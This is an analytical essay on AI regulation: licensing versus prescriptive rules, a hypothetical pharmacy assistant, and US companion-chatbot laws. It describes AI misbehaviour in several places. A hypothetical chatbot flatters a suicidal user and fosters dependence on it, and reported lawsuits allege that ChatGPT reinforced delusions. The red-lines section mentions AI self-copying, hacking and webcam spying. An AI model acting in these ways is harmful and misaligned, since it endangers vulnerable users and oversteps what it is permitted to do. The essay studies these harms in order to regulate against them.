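# Case-by-case licensing of AI deployments versus prescriptive rules for AI behaviour

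## Rules, standards and licences: three ways to require safe AI

Of the legal tools a government can use to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, prescriptive rules and licences differ most. With a prescriptive rule, lawmakers state in advance exactly what a system or its operator must or must not do. Under licensing, nobody may put a system into use until a public authority has examined it and given permission, and the authority can attach conditions to that permission, suspend it or withdraw it. Between rules and licences lie two kinds of standard. Lawyers use the word for open-ended standards, which are general aims such as "reasonably safe"; courts and regulators decide what these mean when they apply them. Engineers use it for technical standards, the detailed documents in which standards bodies set out how to build, test or manage a product.

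Governments already use all three approaches on AI. Some American states have passed laws on how chatbots must behave, the European Union relies on technical standards, and California issues permits for driverless cars. In 2026 the US government began clearing individual frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of the dispute is over whether anyone can describe safe behaviour before seeing the system at work, or whether it depends on design choices and circumstances that only a case-by-case review can take into account.

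That particular case is normally a deployment, meaning a named AI system put to a stated use by a stated operator under stated conditions. The same language model can tutor a child in algebra and renew a heart patient's prescription, but these are separate deployments that can go wrong in very different ways. A system's operating conditions are the places, speeds, weather, users or tasks for which it has approval. People who work on automated vehicles call them the operational design domain.

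Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, divide industry regulation into four methods. Prescriptive regulation, or command-and-control, sets detailed rules on behaviour, technology or process and penalises breaches. Licensing, or prior approval, requires a firm to obtain and keep authorisation. Performance-based regulation sets the result and lets the firm choose the means, while management-based regulation requires the firm to assess its own risks, then write and follow a plan for managing them. Clark and Hadfield add that licensing can be seen as a form of prescriptive regulation. This is true when a licensing office only checks applicants against published requirements, because those requirements then work as rules and the office adds little to them. Licensing is an alternative to rules only to the extent that officials use their judgement about each deployment.

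### One assistant under four kinds of law

A hypothetical pharmacy chain offers an AI assistant that renews prescriptions through an app. Patients with long-standing conditions such as high blood pressure ask it for another three months of a drug they already take. The assistant asks them some questions, checks their record, and either renews the prescription or refers them to a pharmacist. The legal texts that follow are also hypothetical.

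A prescriptive rule might let an automated system renew a prescription only if a clinician wrote the original within the past twelve months, the drug is on a published list, the dose is unchanged, and the patient reports none of eleven named symptoms. A legislature or agency writes these conditions before any such system exists. The operator's engineers can then check their software against them fairly quickly. If the authorities later bring a case, they have to prove that the operator broke the rule. An operator that complied is not liable under the rule, even if its system harmed a patient.

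An open-ended standard would replace all that with a single requirement that the operator take reasonable care for patients' safety. Lawmakers would not specify what reasonable care involves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that the regulated firm interprets the principle and decides how to comply, and a regulator later judges, case by case, whether the firm's conduct was consistent with it. In a lawsuit, a court makes the final decision, generally after a patient has been harmed, and the patient must prove that the care fell short.

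The meaning of reasonable care is unclear when no person made the decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats this as an open problem and proposes a stopgap standard that the AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, which regulators can raise as systems improve. This test is usable for work that can be scored objectively, such as reading medical scans, but it works only partly for renewals. The chain could show that its assistant makes fewer errors overall than pharmacists do, and the patient's lawyer could answer that no pharmacist would have made this particular error.

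Suppose instead that the statute demands "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the rest to a technical standard for clinical software. A committee writes the standard, and much of its labour comes from companies with products to sell. Clark and Hadfield describe firms making volunteer work on such committees part of their employees' jobs. The software then goes through a conformity assessment, in which its maker or an outside body shows that it meets the legal requirements. Where the law allows self-certification, the maker's own declaration is enough and nobody approves the product beforehand. In the EU, as Schuett and colleagues explain, a firm that follows a standard from one of the officially appointed bodies gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legislation behind it. So the maker has to show that it followed the standard, and a regulator who still thinks the product unsafe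 has to overcome that presumption.

Licensing reverses the default. As *The Permit Power Revisited* (Ruhl and Biber, 2014) describes it, the legislature forbids an activity, and an agency may authorise it on terms the agency sets. Here the statute would forbid automated renewal without permission, and the chain would apply with its test results and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this system is safe enough for this use. The terms would emerge from the exchange between the chain and the agency. They might limit the system to forty named drugs and adult patients, and require a pharmacist on call within ten minutes and a weekly check of two hundred renewals drawn at random. The chain bears the burden of proof throughout. If its evidence is weak, the agency refuses the licence, and the chain goes without the system rather than patients bearing the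 risk.

| Instrument | Who supplies the content | When | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Legislature or agency | Before any deployment | The enforcer: that the operator broke the rule |
| Open-ended standard | The operator at first, a court or regulator in the end | Usually after harm | The patient or regulator: that care fell short |
| Technical standard | A standards body's committee | After the statute, before sale | The maker: that it followed the document |
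| Licence | Applicant and authority together | After the statute, before use | The applicant: that this deployment is safe enough |

In practice, these rows overlap. In a 2016 version of their article, Biber and Ruhl distinguish specific permits from general permits. For a specific permit, an agency gathers facts about one applicant and writes terms for that applicant alone. It issues a general permit without a particular applicant, to cover a whole category of activity. A general permit for "automated renewal of blood-pressure drugs" would be hard to distinguish from a rule. Software also changes after approval. One way to handle this is for the authority to approve a change control plan at the outset, listing the later changes that need no new approval. Licensing also exists de facto where developers wait for official clearance that no statute requires.

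### What each one costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the usual economic account of the choice, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to create, because somebody has to investigate the matter and commit to an answer. Standards cost more to use, because everyone subject to one has to predict, probably with a lawyer's help, what a court would decide, and then the court has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires, so conduct tends to follow a rule more closely than a standard that nobody has yet interpreted.

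On this account, it matters a great deal how often the question comes up. One inquiry into safe speeds on a motorway serves every driver who uses it, whereas an inquiry into conduct that occurs once a decade would be mostly wasted. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that Montana asked drivers only to travel at a reasonable speed from 1995 to 1998, and that most drivers would prefer a numerical limit.

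Kaplow also separates when a rule is written from how detailed it is, two questions that people arguing about AI tend to confuse. A rule can be as crude as "no automated renewals" or run to four hundred pages of doses and interactions. When a rule catches harmless conduct (over-inclusive) or misses harmful conduct (under-inclusive), the problem may be that it has too little detail, not that it was written in advance.

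His scheme has two points at which to decide what the law requires, before people act and after. A licence adds a third, after the statute is passed but before any harm occurs. The official deciding on the pharmacy chain's application can examine the actual assistant, which rule-makers could not, and can act before any patient is in hospital, which a court usually cannot. The drawback is that the authority has to review every deployment, including the many that would have caused no harm, while a court sees only those that went wrong.

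Some invented figures show how the trade works. Let writing a rule for automated renewals cost 10 million dollars, and applying it 10,000 dollars per deployment. Let a licensing office cost 1 million to set up and 200,000 for each deployment it reviews. The rule costs 9 million more at the start and saves 190,000 each time, so it is cheaper above about 47 deployments (9,000,000 / 190,000 ≈ 47.4). Now suppose that the rule fits some deployments badly, and that the misfits add 150,000 dollars of expected harm per deployment compared with a case-by-case review. The saving shrinks to 40,000 and the crossover moves up to 225. In general, writing *F* for the set-up costs, *c* for the costs per deployment and *h* for the expected harm from misfit, the two regimes cost the same at

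$$n^* = \frac{F_{rule} - F_{licence}}{c_{licence} - c_{rule} - h}$$

and once *h* passes 190,000 the licence wins at any number of deployments.

| Deployments | Rule, no misfit (millions) | Rule with misfit of 150,000 each (millions) | Licence (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 11 | 26 | 21 |
| 225 | 12.25 | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 170 | 201 |

The answer is most sensitive to the misfit figure, which nobody has. With a misfit of 180,000 dollars, the crossover is at 900 deployments, and with 189,000 dollars it is at 9,000. The figure has to cover both the patients harmed by renewals that the rule allowed and those who went without a safe renewal because the rule forbade it, set against the licensing office's own mistakes and the months that applicants spend waiting. The number of deployments is also partly a choice. If five hundred pharmacies run the same assistant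 in the same way, an authority could review it once or five hundred times.

### The argument that safe behaviour cannot be written down in advance

The oldest form of this argument concerns language. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that any general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases" (quoted in Harvard's *legal theory* notes). Hart later called this feature the open texture of law, an idea that Bix (1991) traces to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Careful drafting cannot remove it, because drafters cannot foresee everything to which people will want to apply a word.

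An American anti-hacking statute from the 1980s makes it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Dickinson recounts how federal courts disagreed for decades over whether this covers a person who may use a database but uses it for a forbidden purpose. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it does not, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. AI law already raises similar uncertainty about what it covers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a study from March 2023, before the EU's AI Act took its final form, in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses in the Act's risk categories. The paper's own example is an AI agent that analyses leases. Once there is a lawsuit over the lease, the same agent may be doing something close to weighing evidence for a court, which could make it high-risk.

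Developers sometimes give an AI system the text of a rule as an instruction, so the system too must apply it to new cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people have difficulty consistently interpreting rules written in ordinary language, and suggests that current AI agents may have more difficulty.

Vague words are only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part. The condition that the dose be unchanged is perfectly clear, but a patient whose kidneys have weakened since the last visit may be in danger precisely because the dose is unchanged. Lon Fuller made a similar objection to Hart, using the example of a working military truck that people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet hardly anyone thinks the rule was meant to keep it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*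 (Schauer, 2008) describes the disagreement: Hart held that rules have clear applications surrounded by uncertain ones, while Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never settle any outcome by itself. Context can defeat a perfectly clear rule even if Fuller's claim goes too far.

The part of the argument most specific to AI is that the safety of the pharmacy's assistant depends on the design of the whole deployment as well as on the assistant's answers. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that one version makes a dangerous error in 1 renewal out of 500, but a pharmacist reviews every renewal and catches nine errors in ten. Dangerous renewals then reach patients at a rate of 1 in 5,000. Another version errs only once in 2,000 renewals, but nobody checks them. A rule about the assistant's outputs would favour the second version, although the first is the safer deployment. Lawmakers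 can also require a hand-over to a human, but they would then have to specify when it must happen, how fast, with what information, and how many cases one pharmacist may handle in an hour, because a pharmacist reviewing sixty an hour provides little protection. Monitoring and limits on use raise the same difficulty. Good monitoring can justify a longer list of permitted drugs, for example, so the right requirement for each safeguard depends on what the operator has done about the others.

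This seems to be a good argument for looking at whole deployments. It is a weaker argument for licences than it first appears, because licensing authorities write rules too. "A pharmacist on call within ten minutes" is a rule for one operator, and it has its own borderline cases, such as whether a pharmacist on the phone to another patient counts as on call. But the authority has a smaller range of cases to foresee, and it can change the wording when it turns out to be wrong.

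### The reply: most law consists of rules

Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, from *The Concept of Law*, opens with the claim that general rules, standards and principles must be the main means of social control in any large group, rather than separate directions to each individual. If people could not understand general standards of conduct without further instruction, he says, nothing we recognise as law could exist. Hart himself drew no conclusion in favour of case-by-case permission.

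Rules have advantages that licensing can't easily match. Anyone can read them, including a small firm without a lawyer in the capital. They apply to friends and enemies of the government alike. They cost little to apply, and an official who wants to bend one has to do it in public. Under licensing, by contrast, a particular official grants permission to a particular applicant. The legal scholar Richard Epstein attacked the permit power as an enormous power in the state, and Ruhl and Biber accept that description even though they defend permits. The power is also in routine use. The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* puts the number of permits that American agencies issue in the millions.

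Many dangerous fields run on detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues mention the US biosafety manual for laboratories, which even specifies where to place hand-washing sinks. Commercial aviation is the most impressive example. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a regime in which a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour, and developers of airborne software follow a technical standard called DO-178. Levy and Perl report no commercial crash that investigators have attributed to a failure of software certified under that standard. However, in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did roughly what its specification required, and the specification itself was dangerous. Aviation also doesn't rely on rules alone, since an airliner's design needs official approval.

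Licensing is also subject to the delays of rule-making. Dickinson describes how American agencies have accumulated so many procedures that even routine rules take a great deal of time and legal work. A rule for a fast-moving technology may therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing agency's criteria for certifying AI models would probably count as general rules themselves, and that the agency would have to publish them for public comment unless it could use an exception, such as those for military matters or emergencies. An agency could avoid this by keeping its criteria vague, but applicants would then have to guess what they were.

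Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly avoid writing AI-specific rules or creating new permit systems, and should let courts apply the general law of negligence, fraud and contract as cases arise. This is a serious option for the pharmacy chain, because an injured patient is easy to identify and courts have long experience with medical error. It looks much less attractive where the harm is spread thinly over many people or is too large for any company to pay for.

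Companies can also game rules. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software recognised an emissions test and adjusted the car's performance to pass it. Any fixed test carries this risk, whoever administers it, but it is harder to prepare for an authority that can invent a new test for each applicant.

Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a scale from broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to detailed rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. They want lawmakers to choose a point on that scale separately for each requirement. Specific rules suit cases where the risk is well understood, it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, and firms have reasons to cut corners. Who should write the detail depends on who has the expertise, how often the text will need updating and whose interests match the public's.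 For frontier models in 2024, they recommended starting mainly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Their stated assumptions include that safety practices are immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them; a reader who rejects those assumptions should want more rules. Regulators can also move from rules towards principles, as the US nuclear regulator did from the 1990s after its detailed requirements had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents.

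In the pharmacy example, this would split the problem in two. Pharmacologists know a great deal about which drugs interact, so a published list can cover those interactions. Far less is known about how a conversational system handles a confused or frightened patient, so a reviewer's judgement has more to add there.

### How much a clean test record proves

Whichever instrument a government chooses, somebody eventually has to find out how often the system fails, and here rule-testers and licensing bodies run into the same arithmetic. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 test renewals without one dangerous error. Its true error rate is not therefore zero. If each renewal independently carries a probability *p* of dangerous error, the chance of *n* clean renewals in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only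 a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure, and gave it as valid for *n* above 30. For the assistant, 3,000 clean renewals put the upper bound at 1 in 1,000. That record is still consistent with a thousand dangerous errors a year at a chain that renews a million prescriptions annually. The testers would need 300,000 clean renewals to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. To reach aviation's one in a billion per hour by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

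The bound is easy to misuse, because it holds only if the *n* clean trials resemble the cases that the system will meet in service, and language models are sensitive to small differences. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor changes to a prompt's format that left its meaning unchanged made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. The bound can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when one combines several such figures. If the assistant has three components and each has passed 3,000 trials, adding the three bounds gives 3 in 1,000, whereas 3,000 clean trials of the whole assistant would give 1 in 1,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer to use everything already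 known about the risk, and warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. This is sensible advice for a statistician with no stake in the result, but a regulator who follows it has to decide how far to believe the applicant's account of what is already known.

A bound is also of little use without a limit to compare it with. Levy and Perl find that the EU's AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all lack one. They propose that an authority publicly set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold, and that systems then pass or fail on a statistical test. Lawmakers could put such a threshold into a rule, and a licensing office could set one for each deployment.

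The test they favour, called RoMA, feeds a model many slightly disturbed copies of an input and records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal curve to those scores and uses the curve's tail to estimate the probability of failure. Unlike counting failures, this can give an estimate even when none occurred in the sample. But it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which Levy and Perl concede does not hold everywhere, for example in language models faced with typing errors. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact answers. That is encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that the method works for a one-in-a-billion threshold or a large language model. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks, so the certificate does not cover a patient who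 lies to the assistant to get more sleeping pills.

A licensing authority can deal with the shortage of evidence by limiting exposure while the evidence comes in. It might allow the chain 3,000 renewals with a pharmacist checking every one, then 30,000 with spot checks, and lift the cap only if the record stays clean. Lawmakers could write the same stages into a rule for everybody, but they would have to choose them without knowing the drugs, the patients or the software. Either way, after a substantial update to the model, someone has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

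## Companion chatbots: behaviour written into state statutes

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to for company, often about personal matters and over weeks or months. In 2025 New York and California each passed a statute on how these systems must behave, and neither requires anyone to examine a chatbot before people start using it. New York enacted its law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, on 9 May 2025, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives its effective date as 5 November 2025. California's governor approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. By late October 2026, eleven states had twelve companion-chatbot laws between them, according to Moen (2026), *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey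 on an app maker's website.

### What the two statutes require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers much the same ground as Article 47, but the duties apply to different people.

| Clause | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state | Anyone who operates or provides an AI companion, including affiliates and beneficial owners |
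| Notice that the user is talking to AI | Where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; always for known minors | All users, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) |
| Timed reminder | Known minors, at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | All users, at least every three hours, with no mention of a break |
| Suicidal users | A published protocol for preventing suicidal content, including referral to a crisis service | A protocol of "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation, including referral |
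| Minors | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions; a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Nothing specific |
| Reporting | Yearly, from 1 July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | None |
| Remedies | An injured person can sue for actual damages or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | The attorney general can seek up to 15,000 dollars a day |

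California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, covering any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". A general assistant such as ChatGPT plausibly fits, even if most people use it for homework. New York's definition depends on how the system is designed. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) lists three elements joined by "and", so a system must retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. An operator whose chatbot never asks such questions could argue that Article 47 does not apply.

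The timed reminder is a purely prescriptive rule, and an investigator with the server logs could check compliance quickly. The suicide clauses are less specific. Both states specify referral to a hotline, but New York otherwise requires only "reasonable efforts", which is an open-ended standard. California requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name any.

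SB 243 itself names no public enforcer. Users can sue only if a violation has injured them, so someone who complains of a missed reminder has to show that its absence contributed to their injury. New York leaves enforcement to the state. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that users have no right to sue, and the penalties go into a suicide prevention fund. At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost about $5.5 million.

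California's annual reports will not reveal much about safety either. Operators must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describe their protocols. The statute bars them from including anything else, so the reports will not cover reminders. Readers will also be unable to interpret the referral count, since 40,000 referrals, for example, could reflect a sensitive detector or many unhappy users.

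### A compliant chatbot and a harmed user

Suppose a nineteen-year-old opens a companion app at 9 p.m., and the app's operator follows both statutes for every user. The app tells her that she is talking to an AI. At 10:40 she writes that she does not want to be alive, and the app detects this and displays a crisis number. She replies that she was exaggerating, and the chatbot accepts this. At midnight the app reminds her that it is not human. By then she has stopped writing anything a detector would flag, though she has mentioned giving her cat to a neighbour and said her family will be relieved. The operator designed the chatbot to be warm and agreeable. It brings up a conversation from March in which she said her sister once laughed at her, tells her it understands her better than her sister does, and offers to keep her company all night. At 2:30 a.m. she logs off and hurts herself.

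She would probably have no claim under SB 243, because the operator gave each notice on time, published its protocol and made the referral, and the chatbot wrote nothing about suicide. In New York, the attorney general could argue that "addressing" suicidal ideation takes more than displaying a phone number, since the protocol "includes but is not limited to" detection and referral. This clause is the vaguest in either statute, but it comes closest to covering what went wrong.

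Most of the damage came from design choices that the clauses do not regulate. The operator let the chatbot use something the user had confided months earlier, made it agreeable, and provided no way for a worrying conversation to reach a person. Article 47 mentions memory only to define which systems it covers. Both laws address session length through the reminder, which the user can ignore.

It is unclear whether the reminder helps. A notice at midnight might prompt a lonely person to ring a friend, or it might remind her at a bad moment that nobody is there. Neither statute includes a reason for the three-hour interval or requires operators to find out what effect their reminders have. In 2026 California's Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing another chatbot bill, acknowledged that the full effects of people turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown. It added that many studies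 point to these chatbots' addictive nature and call for more research. The gap in the evidence also matters in court, because under SB 243 the injured user has to prove causation.

Long conversations are riskier even if the chatbot stays equally careful throughout because, as with the pharmacy's test renewals, each additional reply is another chance of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous for this user. A conversation of 20 replies then has a 1 per cent chance of including a dangerous reply, and a conversation of 400 replies has an 18 per cent chance. If the safeguards weaken after the 200th reply and the rate rises to 1 in 200, the chance over 400 replies becomes 67 per cent. Tests limited to 20 replies could not detect that weakening, so a clean test record can be misleading here too.

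### How both states rewrote their rules in 2026

California's legislators returned to the subject within a year with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill. New York's governor signed a further law, Article 48, on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves Article 47 in place.

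Both new laws protect people under 18 and go well beyond notices and referrals. The details below come from the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and from the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

| Design choice | Adam's Law (main duties from 1 July 2027) | Article 48 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16; only a parent can change the default | No use of health or personal information from an earlier session or more than twelve hours old |
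| Tone | Reasonable measures against disproportionate flattery, romance and claims of special understanding | No flattery, emotional appeals, "personal opinions" or claims to a relationship |
| Escalation to a person | For an imminent threat, an alert to a linked parent or a direct connection to a helpline | No duty to escalate; a ban on discouraging the child from seeking help |
| Session length | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default | No limit |
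| Maximum penalty | 5,000 dollars per affected child for each negligent violation, 15,000 if intentional | 25,000 dollars per violation |

California's statute allows an operator to switch memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only if it has effective controls against "the risk of degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The statute gives limits on multi-turn conversations as an example of such a control.

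How much the time limits achieve depends on whether safeguards weaken within a session. In the example above, 400 replies took five and a half hours, or about 73 an hour. At the same constant error rate, a one-hour cap cuts the chance of a dangerous reply in one session from 18 per cent to about 4 per cent. But a teenager who uses the full two hours every day receives about 1,000 replies a week, with a 40 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous. If the chatbot gets worse as a conversation lengthens, the cap helps much more, because each session ends before the worst part. The daily limit also covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can open another company's app.

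Article 48 shows what can go wrong when legislators write design choices into law one by one. It bans chatbots from using older health information, with no exception for the user's safety. If a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been planning to hurt herself, the chatbot cannot use that information on Tuesday. Article 48 also forbids unprompted questions about emotions unless they respond directly to the user, so a chatbot that noticed a remark and gently asked how she was feeling might break the rule. Adam's Law avoids the problem with older information by exempting what is "necessary to ensure the child's safety".

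The bans on tone, by contrast, are hard to apply. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit, who said that several of New York's twelve categories are broadly worded or undefined. Gluck asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a child that her essay is good might be flattery, encouragement or simply accurate. California prohibits only praise "disproportionate to the context", which is more sensible but no easier to check. New York's attorney general, who enforces the law, may issue regulations to clarify it and may ban more features that simulate companionship, so part of the rule's content will be decided later.

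California's legislature considered but dropped a broader duty, which would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to a minor (CalMatters, 2026). The final law requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they identify. An operator therefore has a much weaker duty to prevent a danger it failed to identify. Outside auditors provide a partial check from 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million, probably including most specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

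The parental alert is also weaker than early reports suggested. Lecher wrote that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text requires at least one of two actions when the operator finds a credible and imminent threat, and giving the child direct access to a helpline is enough. The operator must tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

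Adam's Law also seems to contain a timing mistake. It deletes SB 243's clause on known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexual content, without delaying the deletion until the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Most Californian bills take effect on the following 1 January, so for six months Californian law would apparently require less protection for children than it did in 2026.

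Adults gain little from either revision. The nineteen-year-old would benefit only if an operator chose to treat every user as a child, which both laws allow as an alternative to working out each user's age.

### Enforcement through older law

The most prominent enforcement action of 2026 relied on general consumer-protection statutes. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. OpenAI answered that it had built industry-leading protections for young people, including parental controls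 and break reminders.

The states' complaint is largely about tone, which the 2025 chatbot statutes barely address. In its answer, OpenAI pointed to features that California had already written into law. SB 243 required break reminders for known minors, and Adam's Law, signed a month before the states sued, will require parental controls. A court can weigh the complaint against the answer because consumer-protection law applies a general test of whether a company harmed or deceived its customers. But the court can do so only after people have been hurt, and the next operator will have to work out from the judgment how agreeable a chatbot may be.

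### Illinois: forbidding the use

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bans the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, rather than prescribing how a chatbot should behave. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administration and supplementary support. The act aims to ensure that people who seek therapy get it from qualified professionals and to protect them from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Mondaq's *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* reports that the legislature passed it almost unanimously and that it took effect as soon as the governor signed it, on 1 August 2025. Southern Illinois Now also lists protecting the jobs of the state's therapists among the law's purposes.

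Under a ban like this, legislators don't have to decide how often a chatbot should remind people that it is a machine, or what it should say to a suicidal patient. The ban is also easier to enforce, at least against a company that advertises an AI therapist. According to BillTrack50, the state's professional regulator can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty, which the offender has 60 days to pay.

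The difficulty then becomes deciding what counts as "therapy". An app marketed as a friend, whose users tell it about their panic attacks every night, may do much of what a therapist does without offering therapy. The operator in the earlier example never claimed to treat anyone. Where the ban does apply, it applies regardless of the product's quality. If a chatbot turned out to help people who cannot afford a therapist, Illinois would still forbid it, and the operator would have nobody to present its evidence to.

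Even so, the approach has spread. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois. Adam's Law has a weaker rule for children. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child, unless its makers designed it for that purpose and the US Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. That exception leaves purpose-built chatbots to a federal regulator that reviews devices one at a time. Utah, by contrast, has negotiated terms with individual AI services.

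### The case for writing the rules anyway

The first argument for these statutes is that they can be passed quickly. Digital Policy Alert dates the introduction of SB 243 to 30 January 2025, so the law took effect eleven months after it was introduced. A licensing office would have needed staff, an application procedure and criteria before it could review its first chatbot, while children were already using the products. The drawback is that legislators have to keep revising laws passed this quickly. SB 243's clause on minors will have lasted one year if it lapses when it appears to. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse points out that operators also have little time to prepare for Article 48, which takes effect about two months after the governor signed it.

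A specific duty is also easier for a court to enforce. A judge can determine whether an app displayed a crisis number after a user wrote that she wanted to die, without deciding how a good companion should behave. Kaplow's point about frequency applies strongly here because the same few situations recur in millions of conversations, and legislators need to decide only once how apps should respond. A small operator can read the requirement and build the safeguard in a week, so a company has no good excuse for leaving it out.

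Neither of the 2025 laws needed a new agency. New York gave enforcement to its attorney general, and California relied on lawsuits by injured users and on an existing office. California's 2026 revision is moving away from that simplicity by adding risk assessments before release and independent audits. It starts to resemble a review of each product in which the operator chooses and pays the reviewer.

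These arguments are strongest for a minimum set of precautions, which is how California's drafters treated SB 243. The statute adds to an operator's duties under other laws without removing any of them. The nineteen-year-old could therefore still sue for negligence, although the operator would show the jury that it had sent its reminders on time.

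## Behavioural red lines: rules that are easy to state and hard to verify

The chatbot statutes are weakest where legislators try to define good conversation. Behavioural red lines are easier to define. Their supporters would forbid a few acts that hardly anyone wants from any AI system, whoever asks for them, and make developers prove before release that their systems will not commit them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent advocate of red lines, told journalists in January 2025 that AI systems should not copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons (China Daily, 2025).

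This is probably the best case yet for prescriptive rules on AI. People who disagree about where safe behaviour ends can still agree that an AI system should stay out of a hospital's records, just as a park-keeper can turn away a car under Hart's rule without deciding whether the rule also covers roller skates. The rule also requires no knowledge of the particular deployment. An algebra tutor and a pharmacy assistant need different safeguards, but neither should copy itself onto another company's servers.

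### Writing the line

Russell and eight co-authors developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They separate unacceptable uses, in which a person misuses a system, from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must avoid even when they would help with a legitimate request. One of their examples is an AI agent that spies through webcams because this helps it do what its user wants. Laws on misuse mostly punish people afterwards, whereas a law on behaviour can also tell developers how to design the system.

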